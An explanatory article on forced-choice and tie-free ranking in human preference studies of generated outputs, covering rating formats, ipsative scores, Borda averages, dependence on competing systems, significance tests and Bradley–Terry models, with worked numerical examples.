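# Forced-choice ranking in human preference studies of model outputs: how it changes the scores and what they can show

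## How raters are asked to score competing outputs

In forced-choice ranking, a person comparing several outputs may not rank any two of them as equal. Researchers use it in human preference studies, where people called raters judge what generative systems produce, such as summaries, translations, images, animations or web pages. A typical study runs every system on the same set of inputs, such as news articles, and shows raters the outputs without revealing which system made each one. The outputs that a rater judges together for one input form a group. Researchers then combine the answers from many groups and raters to decide which system people prefer.

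Human evaluation used to be rare in some fields. In *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023) counted only 3 papers with human evaluation among the 103 at the 2008 SIGGRAPH conference, a leading venue for computer graphics. Online crowdwork then made it easy to collect many judgements, but Bylinskii and colleagues argue that researchers often did so without much thought for study design. One design decision, the form in which raters must answer, limits what researchers can conclude from the results.

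### Four summaries of one article

Suppose four systems each summarise the same newspaper article, producing summaries A, B, C and D. A rater reads all four and thinks A is excellent, B and C are both good and about equal, and D is poor. The answer the rater submits depends on the format.

| Format | The rater's answer | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 2 | A level for each summary; ties | Differences smaller than a scale point |
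| Choice between two, no ties | A over B, C and D; B and C over D; B over C (or C over B) | The direction of each preference | Level; size of the gaps; the tie |
| Ranking with ties | A > B = C > D | The order, including the tie | Level; size of the gaps |
| Ranking without ties | A > B > C > D (or A > C > B > D) | An order | Level; size of the gaps; the tie |
| Unique scores, 1 to 10 | A 9, B 7, C 6, D 3 | An order and some spacing | The tie; a clear meaning for each number |

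An absolute rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, without regard to the other outputs. For summaries the scale usually runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), according to *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), and a rater often scores several qualities separately. Researchers tend to call any such scale a Likert scale, although the original ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text, or 56%, used one. A reader who has never seen summaries A, B or C can still tell from D's score of 2 that the rater thought it poor. The distances between scores are less trustworthy, because the step from 2 to 3 may not feel as large to the rater as the step from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) traces this worry back to the earliest contests in text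 generation.

Four summaries make six pairs. The rater has a clear answer for five of them but not for B against C, where it matters whether the rater can call a tie. *Glance Forcing* (2026), a paper on video generation, had three annotators watch each pair of videos side by side and pick the better one or call a tie. *TIT-Score* (2025) also allowed ties when 15 annotators compared images from 13 systems. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added, and 13 systems make 78 pairs for each prompt. Raters comparing pairs can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and then C to A, which no ranking permits.

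Best-worst scaling is a related method that takes less work, because the rater names only the best and the worst of a group. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that with four items, those two answers give the order of five of the six pairs. In the example, the rater would name A and D and would never have to rank B against C.

In a ranking task, raters put all the outputs in order at once. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, had two researchers rank four machine-written research proposals on each of ten topics, once for each of five criteria. They then converted each ranking into six pairwise results, so an answer such as "B > A = C > D" gave five wins and a tie. Other studies convert ranks into numbers. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), annotators ranked six systems, and an output with rank r received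 (6 − r)/5, which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. Two outputs that tied for second and third were both ranked 2.5 and received 0.7 each.

A tie option creates its own difficulty because people differ in how readily they use it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one of the two annotators declared ties in 30 to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The other annotator, and two language models that judged the same proposals, never declared ties in more than 17%. The two people gave identical answers only 44% of the time but favoured opposite proposals in just 10% of comparisons. These figures are rough because they come from two annotators and ten topics, but most of the disagreement was clearly about when to declare a tie.

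Ranking without ties prevents raters from marking outputs as equal. In *CAST* (2026), a paper on turning video into animated characters, 18 participants ranked three animations at a time, and the interface would not let them continue until they had used each of the ranks 1, 2 and 3 exactly once. The study used the resulting 360 rankings to compute how often each system came first and its mean rank. Under this rule, a rater of the four summaries would have to put B above C or C above B, and readers of the data could not tell that this choice was nearly random while the one between A and D was not. Forced ordering may have reduced the reliability of rankings in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), where ranking gave more reliable results than a Likert scale for coherence but not for repetition. The suggested reason, which the paper presents as speculation, is that many summaries were about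 equally free of repetition, so ordering them without ties was "potentially arbitrary".

Unique scores look like ratings, but the rater must give every output in the group a different number, on a scale with more points than there are outputs. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) used this method to compare eight web page generators, with whole numbers from 1 to 10. The extra points let a rater leave gaps, so D's 3 can show that the rater thought it was much worse than the others. But the one-point gap between B and C exists only because ties weren't allowed, and C's 6 depends on which numbers were still free as well as on the rater's opinion of C.

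If four worse summaries in the same order of quality replaced the original four, the absolute ratings would drop, perhaps to 3, 2, 2 and 1, but the rankings and pairwise choices would stay the same. Unique scores might drop or stay the same, depending on whether the rater treats 10 as "perfect" or as "best of these four", and a reader cannot tell which from the scores alone.

### Why researchers turned to comparison

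Rankings discard a lot of information, but they are popular largely because raters use scoring scales differently. Suppose a second person agrees with the first about every summary but marks more harshly, giving 4, 3, 3 and 1 instead of 5, 4, 4 and 2. The two give every summary a different score, yet both would rank them A > B = C > D. Scale-use differences like this one are differences in how high, how low or how widely people score, apart from any difference of opinion about the outputs. A preference for one part of the scale, such as the middle, is called scale region bias.

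People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and showed them 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of these repeats the same worker gave a different number, by 1.27 points on average, and the inconsistency grew with the time between the two ratings. These were single terms, so the rate for whole summaries may differ. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on dialogue systems, points out that comparisons require less consistency, because a rater only has to look at two dialogues rather than hold one standard across everything they rate, as absolute scoring requires.

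To correct for harsh and lenient raters, researchers can subtract each rater's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. The result, a z-score, shows how far an output is above or below that rater's average. This works perfectly for the two raters of the four summaries, whose z-scores are identical. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), a study of the yearly machine translation contests, explains when it fails. If two raters have scored different material, a higher mean may come from leniency or from better translations, and standardising removes the difference in either case. In one toy example, a raw score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 in a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100. Standardising can therefore reintroduce the dependence on neighbouring outputs that absolute rating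 was meant to avoid.

Ratings also bunch together, which is called score clustering. If most systems are decent, most summaries get a 4, and averages that differ only in the second decimal place make it hard to tell which system is better. Some clustering is unavoidable, because eight outputs rated on a five-point scale must produce ties. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that raters sometimes want to place an item between two points, but warn that a finer scale may overwhelm people and make them less consistent. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), however, found a ten-point scale more reliable than a five-point one, though the longer scale did little to stop raters from favouring different parts of it.

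Researchers usually want to know whether their system beats the others. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026), on drawing letters and symbols in a given style, defends its pairwise study on the grounds that a choice between two results answers this question directly and is easier for non-experts to make consistently than an absolute rating. Comparison can also save time. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* mentions a 2007 study of machine translation in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked.

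*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) uses absolute rating instead of comparison, although it grants that comparison is usually easier and tends to give consistent answers. Comparison shows only how good images are relative to others in the same set, so a team that tests a new system next year cannot place it against this year's results unless both studies share baseline systems. Knowles similarly complains that ranking translations hides how close a good system comes to a perfect translation and how poor a bad one is. One solution is to collect both ratings and rankings. For *Automating Multi-View Quality Assessment of 3D Annotation Layouts* (2026), the same 12 participants first rated layouts and then ranked three layouts of each object without ties.

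Absolute ratings and forced choices can rank the same systems differently. In *R3L*, a paper on programs that arrange furniture in virtual rooms, Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) had people rate four systems and had other participants choose between pairs of rooms. Holodeck came second in the ratings for both realism and functionality but last in the pairwise choices, with an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 1276 against 1308 for the next lowest. The difference in format probably doesn't fully explain this result. Holodeck also had the lowest rating for following the instructions, and someone picking an overall winner may weigh that heavily. But an overall preference combines several qualities into one verdict without showing how much each one counted.

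### Two meanings of "forced choice"

In one use of the term, forced choice means that ties are not allowed, so the rater must say which output is better even when indifferent or torn. How people choose in that position is an open question. They might pick at random, or they might follow a rule that always favors the same kind of answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulated several such habits and then estimated the person's underlying preferences from the forced answers. Picking at random added noise but did not bias the estimate, whereas other habits each biased it in their own way. The error was large enough to matter, between 14 and 24% of the worst case, although choices based on the estimate were on average only slightly worse.

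The term is also used for labelling tasks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a task forced choice when the rater must select a single option for each item, even if several seem reasonable. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every reasonable option. Someone who finds a comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another must answer yes or no under forced choice, but could tick both in a response set. A comparison with the options win, tie and lose is forced choice in this sense if the rater may pick only one, but it is not forced choice in the sense that rules out ties. Bylinskii and colleagues also give "two-alternative forced choice" as a name for the ordinary A-or-B question.

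From here on, forced choice means that raters may not rate outputs as tied. The unique-score rule is the version in which raters must give every output in a group a different number.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers often judge a scoring format by how well its raters agree, which they can measure with several statistics. Kappa measures how often raters give the same answer beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance level. If two raters would agree half the time by chance but actually agree three-quarters of the time, kappa is 0.5. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Kendall's W measures agreement among several raters who rank the same outputs, and runs from 0, when every output has the same average rank, to 1, when all the rankings are identical. The intra-class correlation is the share of the variation in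 scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than differences between raters or noise.

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of format. The harsh and the lenient rater of the four summaries never give the same number, so their unweighted kappa is slightly below zero, but their Kendall's W, with the usual correction for ties, is 1. Their intra-class correlation depends on the version used, since some versions count a constant offset between raters as disagreement and others ignore it. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, reports an intra-class correlation of 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for pairwise choices, but a weighted kappa of 0.14 and 0.23 on the same judgements. Both statistics are higher for the pairwise format, but a reader who saw only the kappas would think the raters barely agreed.

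## Theory: what a ban on ties does to the scores in one group

The unique-score rule determines much of a rater's answer before the rater sees any output. Let k be the number of outputs in a group and m the highest score on a scale that starts at 1. The calculations below use k = 8 and m = 10, as in the web page comparison in *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting*.

### Limits on the total, the extremes and the spread

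A rater who gives eight outputs different scores from 1 to 10 leaves two numbers unused. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, so the scores add up to 55 minus the sum of the two unused numbers. The total is largest, at 52, when the rater skips 1 and 2, and smallest, at 36, when the rater skips 9 and 10. The average score in the group therefore lies between 36/8 = 4.5 and 52/8 = 6.5. For k outputs and scores from 1 to m, the limits are (k + 1)/2 and m − (k − 1)/2.

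These limits apply to every group, so they also apply to any collection of groups. If eight systems each contribute one output to every group, the mean of their eight average scores must fall between 4.5 and 6.5, regardless of how good the systems are.

The rule also limits the highest and lowest scores. If the worst output scored 4, the group would need eight different scores from 4 to 10, and there are only seven. The worst output therefore gets at most 3, and by the same reasoning the best gets at least 8. Each place in the order has only three possible scores: 1 to 3 for the worst output, 2 to 4 for the second worst, and so on up to 8 to 10 for the best.

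The ban on ties also limits the standard deviation of the eight scores. It is smallest when the scores are consecutive, such as 3 to 10. The variance is then (k² − 1)/12 = 5.25 with k = 8, and the standard deviation is 2.29. The standard deviation is largest when the scores are 1 to 4 and 7 to 10. The squared distances from the mean of 5.5 then add up to 82, so the variance is 82/8 = 10.25 and the standard deviation is 3.20. If ties were allowed, the standard deviation could range from 0, with all outputs scored equally, to 4.5, with half at 1 and half at 10. Under the ban, even a rater who saw eight copies of the same page would have to spread their scores over at least seven points, so widely spread scores are no evidence that raters saw large differences.

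### When the numbers also carry labels

Many rating scales attach a description to each point. In the web page study, 10 meant "Perfect", 8 "Good", 7 "Decent", 3 "Very Poor" and 1 "Completely Unusable". These descriptions are absolute, so a page should get a 3 if its layout is mostly broken and most of its content is unreadable, whatever the other seven pages look like.

If a rater sees eight pages that all fit the description of an 8, only one of them can get an 8. Two others can get 9 and 10, which is too generous, and the remaining five must get lower scores. At least one page has to get a 3 or less, so the rater must describe a good page as mostly broken. Even the most accurate scores available, 3 through 10, are off by an average of 2.25 points per page. If all eight pages are blank instead, at least one must get an 8 or higher.

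This conflict arises whenever two outputs deserve the same label, even if the rest of the group varies in quality, because at least one of the two must get a wrong label. If one page is excellent and the other seven are very bad, those seven need seven different numbers, so the highest-scored of them gets at least a 7, or "Decent".

The study's instructions pushed the scores further apart. Raters were to start by giving the best page a high score, such as 10 or 9, and the worst a low one, such as 1 or 2, and then fit the others in between. A rater who followed those examples literally could not give the most generous set of scores, 3 to 10, and had to rate the worst page "Broken" or worse.

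Raters can respond to the conflict by keeping the order and ignoring the labels, or by applying the labels where they can and giving the other outputs whatever numbers remain. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* acknowledges that its forced scores rank the pages rather than measure their absolute quality, so the labels are little more than a guide to ordering the pages.

### Ipsative scores

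Psychologists met the same problem in personality questionnaires that ask people to rank statements, such as "I am careful over detail" and "I enjoy working with others", by how well each describes them. They call the resulting scores ipsative, from the Latin for "self", because each score has meaning only relative to the same person's other scores. Raymond Cattell coined the word in 1944. *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines scores as ipsative if they add up to the same total for every person. *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love all three and the other would dread them.

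A full ranking of eight outputs is strictly ipsative because the numbers 1 to 8 always add up to 36. Unique scores from 1 to 10 are partially ipsative because their total can vary, but only within a limited range.

Because the total is constant, an output can gain points only if others lose them. Suppose a ranking of eight outputs gives 8 points for first place and 1 for last. If a team improves its system enough to move its output from fifth place to first, that output's score rises from 4 to 8, and the four outputs it overtook lose one point each, although they haven't changed. A scale of 1 to 10 leaves two numbers spare, which softens this effect but doesn't remove it, because a rater who has already used 3 to 10 cannot raise any output without lowering another.

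A worked example by Clemans shows how far this can distort comparisons between people. He took ten fictitious students with scores on four attributes and shifted each student's scores so that they added up to 100. On the first attribute, one student's score fell from 58 to 23.5 and another's fell from 50 to 29.2. Their order reversed because the student who had been ahead was even better on the other attributes. All ten students had the same score on the fourth attribute before the shift, but afterwards that attribute varied the most. Similarly, a system that makes equally good web pages for every paper can receive very different scores from paper to paper, depending on how its competitors do.

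According to Abdi, ipsative data allow comparisons between the things ranked but not between the people ranking them. This limit usually matters less to researchers who rank outputs than to psychologists, because preference studies mainly compare the outputs. But researchers can't compare scores across groups, since an output that scores 6 in a strong group may be better than one that scores 9 in a weak group.

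A researcher can also make scores ipsative after collecting them, by subtracting each person's mean. Jackson and Alwin (1980), in *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, distinguish this transformation from measurement procedures that produce ipsative scores directly. A researcher who has centred absolute ratings can go back to the originals, but under a ban on ties the rater never recorded an absolute level.

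### Why the scores correlate negatively

The constant total also determines how the scores of different outputs move together. Suppose the k outputs are interchangeable, meaning that each is equally likely to take any place in the order. Their scores then all have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their total is

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ².

In a full ranking the total never changes, so this variance is zero, and solving for ρ gives

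ρ = −1/(k − 1).

The correlation is −1 for two outputs, −0.5 for three, about −0.14 for eight and −0.03 for thirty. Clemans derived the same value for centred scores and proved that it doesn't depend on how strongly the original scores correlated, as long as every pair correlated equally. If eight systems all did well on easy papers and badly on hard ones, their absolute ratings would rise and fall together, but a ranking would show none of this shared pattern.

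Unique scores from 1 to 10 allow slightly more variety. If raters were equally likely to give any permitted answer, the correlation would be −1/9, or about −0.11. The highest possible correlation is only 0.04, which occurs when half the raters use 3 to 10 and the other half use 1 to 8. Absolute ratings from a mix of harsh and lenient raters can have correlations close to 1.

Clemans proved that the covariances between a set of ipsative scores and any measure outside the ranking add up to zero. Suppose a researcher ranks eight systems on many papers and wants to know whether longer papers lead to worse web pages. If some systems rank lower on long papers, others must rank higher, even if all eight pages got worse.

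Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, attribute these problems to the scoring, not to forced choice itself. They argue that adding up ranks treats relative judgements as absolute ratings. Instead, they fit a statistical model of how people choose between statements and use it to estimate each person's absolute level on each trait. This remedy has limits even in personality testing. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) combined 49 samples that had both forced-choice and ordinary ratings of the same traits. Model-based scores were less ipsative than simple sums, but the modelling did not fully solve the problem unless some blocks mixed statements of unequal desirability.

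For a single ranking of web pages the obstacle is more basic, because no model can recover a level from the order alone.

### Scale-use differences and the two spare numbers

In return, researchers get some protection from differences in how people use a rating scale. In pilot studies for the web page comparison, these differences were so large that the researchers considered comparisons of raw scores unreliable. Forced choice can also reduce the halo effect. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe this effect in ratings of colleagues, where people often give high marks for everything to someone who impressed them in one respect.

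Forcing people to distinguish between items can bring out real information. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite work by Bartram in which managers assessed workplace behaviour, and forced choice raised correlations with related personal attributes by as much as 50% over ordinary ratings. But those managers were comparing several behaviours of one person, which are more likely to differ than eight competent summaries of the same article.

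If the scale had only eight points, the rule would remove every difference in how high people score or how widely they spread their scores. All raters would use the same eight numbers, and only the order could differ. With ten points, each rater skips two numbers, which allows 45 possible sets of scores, so some differences remain. The table shows five of these sets.

| Unused numbers | Scores from best to worst | Mean | Standard deviation | Possible meaning |
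|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 6.50 | 2.29 | Lenient rater or strong group |
| 9 and 10 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.50 | 2.29 | Harsh rater or weak group |
| 5 and 6 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.50 | 3.20 | Four good outputs and four bad ones |
| 3 and 4 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | Two outputs far behind the rest |
| 8 and 9 | 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.75 | 2.73 | One output far ahead |

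Two raters who agree on the order can differ by at most 2 points on any output, compared with 9 on a free ten-point scale. Even a difference of 2 points or less is ambiguous, since it may reflect either leniency or a strong group.

Raters also have to use the same two unused numbers to show both how good the outputs are overall and how far apart they are. A rater who leaves out the bottom two numbers, to signal that even the worst output is acceptable, has none left to mark a gap higher up. Neighbouring outputs can never be more than 3 points apart, however large the difference in quality.

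### Breaking a tie between equal outputs

Suppose a rater finds outputs B and C equally good but must give them neighbouring scores, such as 7 and 6. Let p be the probability that B gets the higher score. B then leads C by 1 point with probability p and trails by 1 point otherwise, so its expected lead is 2p − 1 points.

If the rater effectively breaks the tie at random, p is 0.5 and the expected lead is zero. Each judgement is off by a point, but the errors average out over many judgements. Over n independent judgements, the average lead has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 points for 100 judgements and 0.05 for 400. A tie option would have recorded zero every time, so random tie-breaking reduces precision without favouring either output. Precision falls further when more outputs are tied. If a rater finds all eight outputs equal and gives them consecutive numbers in random order,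 the lead of one over another has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.46 points, and averaging 100 judgements reduces it only to 0.35.

A habit that favours B is more harmful. With p at 0.6, B's expected lead is 0.2 points however many judgements the researchers collect, but its standard error keeps shrinking. The false lead is about twice its standard error after 100 judgements and about four times after 400, so a larger study makes a difference that no rater perceived look more certain. If only a quarter of the groups contain such a tie, the bias in B's average lead falls to 0.05 points.

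Screen position is one possible source of bias, and it clearly affects language models used as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve of them on pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. The judges picked the response shown first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the response shown second both times in 4.2%. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* warns that some human survey respondents fill in rankings by geometric pattern, regardless of their preferences.

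If annotators break ties by position, shuffling the outputs in every group makes the tie-breaking random, because each system then benefits as often as it suffers. Shuffling does not fix rankings that annotators enter in a set pattern, ignoring the outputs. With shuffling, those rankings give every system the same score on average, so if they make up a fifth of all rankings, a real lead of 1 point shrinks to 0.8.

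Length is harder to deal with because an output keeps its length wherever it appears on the screen. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. The longer responses may have been better, so this figure doesn't show how often people broke ties by length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. In its original comparisons, the longer output was almost always the one designed to be better, so the researchers reversed which output was longer and had 12 annotators judge 300 pairs again. This could not isolate a bias towards length, because rewriting an output to a new word count may also change its quality.

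*AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer to testing true ties, though with automated judges instead of people. When two spoken responses had equal ratings but different lengths, every judge tended to prefer the longer one. The ranking of the systems barely changed, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and partly because the preference for length did not favour particular systems. Often it does favour some systems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research on crowdsourced human preferences in which controlling for length substantially reordered the models.

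The effect can be very large when one system consistently writes more than its competitors. If raters found all eight outputs in every group equally good but always ranked longer ones higher, the system that wrote the most would score at least 7 points above the one that wrote the least on a ten-point scale. Shuffling the order in which outputs appear on screen would not reduce that gap.

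## Theory: what an average preference score says about a system

Preference studies usually report each system's average score over all raters and inputs. If raters rank every group in full, this average depends only on how often the system beat each of its competitors.

### The average as a sum of win rates

Suppose raters rank k systems in every group without ties, and the best output gets k points and the worst gets 1. Each output's score is then 1 plus the number of outputs below it. Third place out of eight has five outputs below it and scores 6. Let p(i, j) be the win rate of system i against system j, which is the share of groups in which the rater placed i above j. Averaging over all groups gives

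average score of i = 1 + the sum of p(i, j) over the other k − 1 systems.

A system that averages 6.25 among eight therefore has win rates against its seven competitors that add up to 5.25, an average of 75%. This holds for any raters and any systems. It also holds if raters can declare ties, as long as tied outputs split the points for their places equally and each tie counts as half a win.

Voting theorists call this total the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as an election method in the 18th century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the Borda score of an output as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random competitor. This probability is the average win rate, so it ranks systems in the same order as the average score.

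When eight outputs get unique scores from 1 to 10, two numbers go unused, and each output's score also rises by one point for every unused number below it. An average of 7.3 could therefore come from a mean win rate anywhere between 61% and 90%, and a reader needs the raw scores to tell which. The unused numbers can also change the order of two systems. A system that beats another by 1 point in 60% of groups and loses by 3 points in the rest wins more often, but its average is 0.6 points lower.

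### Why a larger gap need not mean a larger difference

With only two systems, where the preferred output scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap between their average ranks is 2p − 1, where p is the leader's win rate. Suppose true quality is measured on a 100-point scale. If system W is 1 point better than X on every input and every rater notices, W wins every time and the averages are 2 and 1. In another study, system Y is 40 points better than Z on 70% of inputs and 1 point worse on the rest, so Y wins 70% of the time and the averages are 1.7 and 1.3. W has the larger lead in average rank, even though it is only 1 point better than its competitor and Y is nearly 28 points better on average.

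Real raters often miss a 1-point difference, which would bring W's win rate closer to 50%. Win rates therefore give some information about the size of a quality difference, but only relative to how noisy the raters are. Careful raters would produce a larger gap in win rate between the same two systems than careless raters would.

When raters disagree, the win rate also doesn't show how strongly each side prefers its choice. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer one system and 40% strongly prefer the other. The first system's win rate is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the majority's preference were strong and the minority's slight. Halpern and colleagues show that, except in a special case, win rates are not enough to determine which of two outputs benefits people more in total. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* adds that someone may reasonably reject a system that wins most comparisons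 if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which everybody is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. Collecting several comparisons from each person can help distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues cite research in which two comparisons per person were enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of rater. A full ranking of eight outputs contains 28 comparisons by one person, but researchers lose this information if they publish only the averages.

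### How the other systems change the order

The average score is a sum over competitors, so it depends on which competitors the researchers chose. Suppose 100 raters rank systems A, B and C, 60 in the order A, B, C and 40 in the order B, C, A.

| System | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average score | Average score without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
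| B | 40% | – | 100% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 1.4 | – |

B has the highest average, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the researchers drop C, which came last, A leads B by 1.6 to 1.4, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Including C raised B's average relative to A's because C never ranked above B but ranked above A in 40% of the rankings.

In general, adding a system C changes A's lead over B by p(A, C) − p(B, C). Here the change is −0.4, which turns A's lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.2. If the researchers included six near-identical versions of C instead of one, B would lead by 2.2 points, with an average of 7.4 to A's 5.2.

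Such candidate sets are realistic, because researchers often test a new system alongside weaker versions of it. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a researcher who compares a new algorithm and several weaker variants with an existing one. Suppose there are three variants, and the new algorithm and the old one each win half the time. When the old one wins, the new one comes second. When the new one wins, its variants also beat the old one, which comes last. If first place scores 5 and last place scores 1, the new algorithm averages 4.5 and the old one 3, even though neither is better head to head.

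B could be the right winner in the example with 100 raters, since nobody puts it last and 40% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable outputs, and that critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones. A team choosing a system for everyone might want B. The direct comparison is more useful for finding out whether most people prefer A to B.

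Head-to-head majorities don't depend on the other systems, but they may not produce an order. If a third of raters rank the systems A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. All three systems have an average rank of 2. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking either lets other options affect the order of a pair or violates another basic requirement, such as respecting unanimous preferences or not letting one voter decide everything.

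### Confidence intervals

The usual formula for the standard error of a difference assumes independent observations, but scores within a ranking are negatively correlated, so the gap between two systems varies more than the formula predicts. If the rankings are in random order, the true standard error of the gap is 41% larger than the formula gives with two systems, and 7% larger with eight. Researchers can correct for this by taking the difference between the two systems' scores in each ranking and calculating the mean and standard error from those differences.

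A larger error comes from treating every group as new evidence when the same people and inputs appear repeatedly. Suppose five raters each judge the same 40 inputs, which makes 200 groups. A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 1 point between raters, 1 point between inputs and 3 points from everything else. Treating the 200 groups as independent gives a standard error of √(11/200), or 0.23 points. But there are only five raters and 40 inputs, so the correct variance is

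1/5 + 1/40 + 9/200 = 0.27,

and the standard error is 0.52. Ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.45, because most of the uncertainty comes from having five raters.

Bootstrapping can account for variation among both raters and inputs. The researchers draw raters at random with replacement until they have as many as in the real study, and do the same with inputs. They take the whole ranking for each drawn combination of rater and input, and recalculate every system's average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps between two systems' averages gives an interval for the lead. If the researchers resampled only the inputs, the interval would apply to these particular raters and not to people in general. With five raters, even the full procedure is rough, because five people are too few to show how much raters differ.

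### Significance tests for ranks

Researchers often begin with the Friedman test, which checks whether the rankings are compatible with all systems being equally good. If they are, every order within a group is equally likely and each system should average about (k + 1)/2. With n independent groups, the test statistic is

12n / (k(k + 1)) × the sum over systems of (average score − (k + 1)/2)².

For the 100 raters above, the averages differ from 2 by 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6. Their squares add up to 0.56, which gives a statistic of 56. The 5% threshold for three systems is about 6, so the raters clearly did not rank at random. But the test doesn't show which systems differ, and it would be invalid if ten people had each supplied ten of the rankings.

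Many researchers then compare average ranks pair by pair to find out which systems differ. In this follow-up, often called the Nemenyi test, two systems count as different if the gap between their average ranks exceeds a multiple of √(k(k + 1)/(6n)). *MARS* (2026), a paper on statistics for comparing classifiers, describes the test as widely adopted but conservative, meaning that it often misses real differences.

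Benavoli and colleagues object that the result of comparing two systems depends on which others are in the study. In one of their examples, algorithms A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a direct test shows no difference. After they add three more algorithms, A's average rank is 2 and B's is 3.5, and the difference is significant in the follow-up test.

The test can also miss a real difference. In a second example, B is clearly better than A, and a direct test on 20 datasets detects this 94% of the time. When three much stronger algorithms are added, the test on average ranks detects it only 4.6% of the time. The gap between A and B hasn't changed, but the test assumes more random variation when there are more algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They compared two classifiers on 54 datasets, together with each pair from five others,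 and the test found a significant difference between the original two in seven of the ten cases.

If 1,000 raters ranked A, B and C in the same proportions as in the example, the test on average ranks would find B significantly better than A. A sign test, which only counts how many raters preferred each of the two, would find A significantly better than B. Both results would be far beyond the usual significance threshold, and they would conflict because the two tests measure different things.

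Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a correction for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test is more powerful because it also uses the sizes of the differences. That works for their accuracy figures, but in a ranking the difference between A and B depends on how many other outputs the rater placed between them. For forced rankings, only the sign test is unaffected by the other systems. It requires independent judgements, so researchers with raters who each make several judgements should bootstrap the head-to-head win rate instead.

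### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

Instead of averaging ranks, researchers can estimate a strength for each system from the pattern of wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, every system has a positive strength s, and the probability that i beats j is

s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, a system of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The odds also multiply across pairs. If A beats B three times for every loss and B beats C twice for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

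The main advantage of the Bradley–Terry model is that it corrects for differences in opponents' strength. Suppose one system has strength 2 and faces only opponents of strength 1, while another has strength 4 and faces only opponents of strength 8. The first wins 67% of its comparisons and the second 33%, so the weaker system has the higher raw win rate. Bradley–Terry can rank the two correctly if other comparisons connect their sets of opponents. This matters in large studies where each rater sees only a few of the systems.

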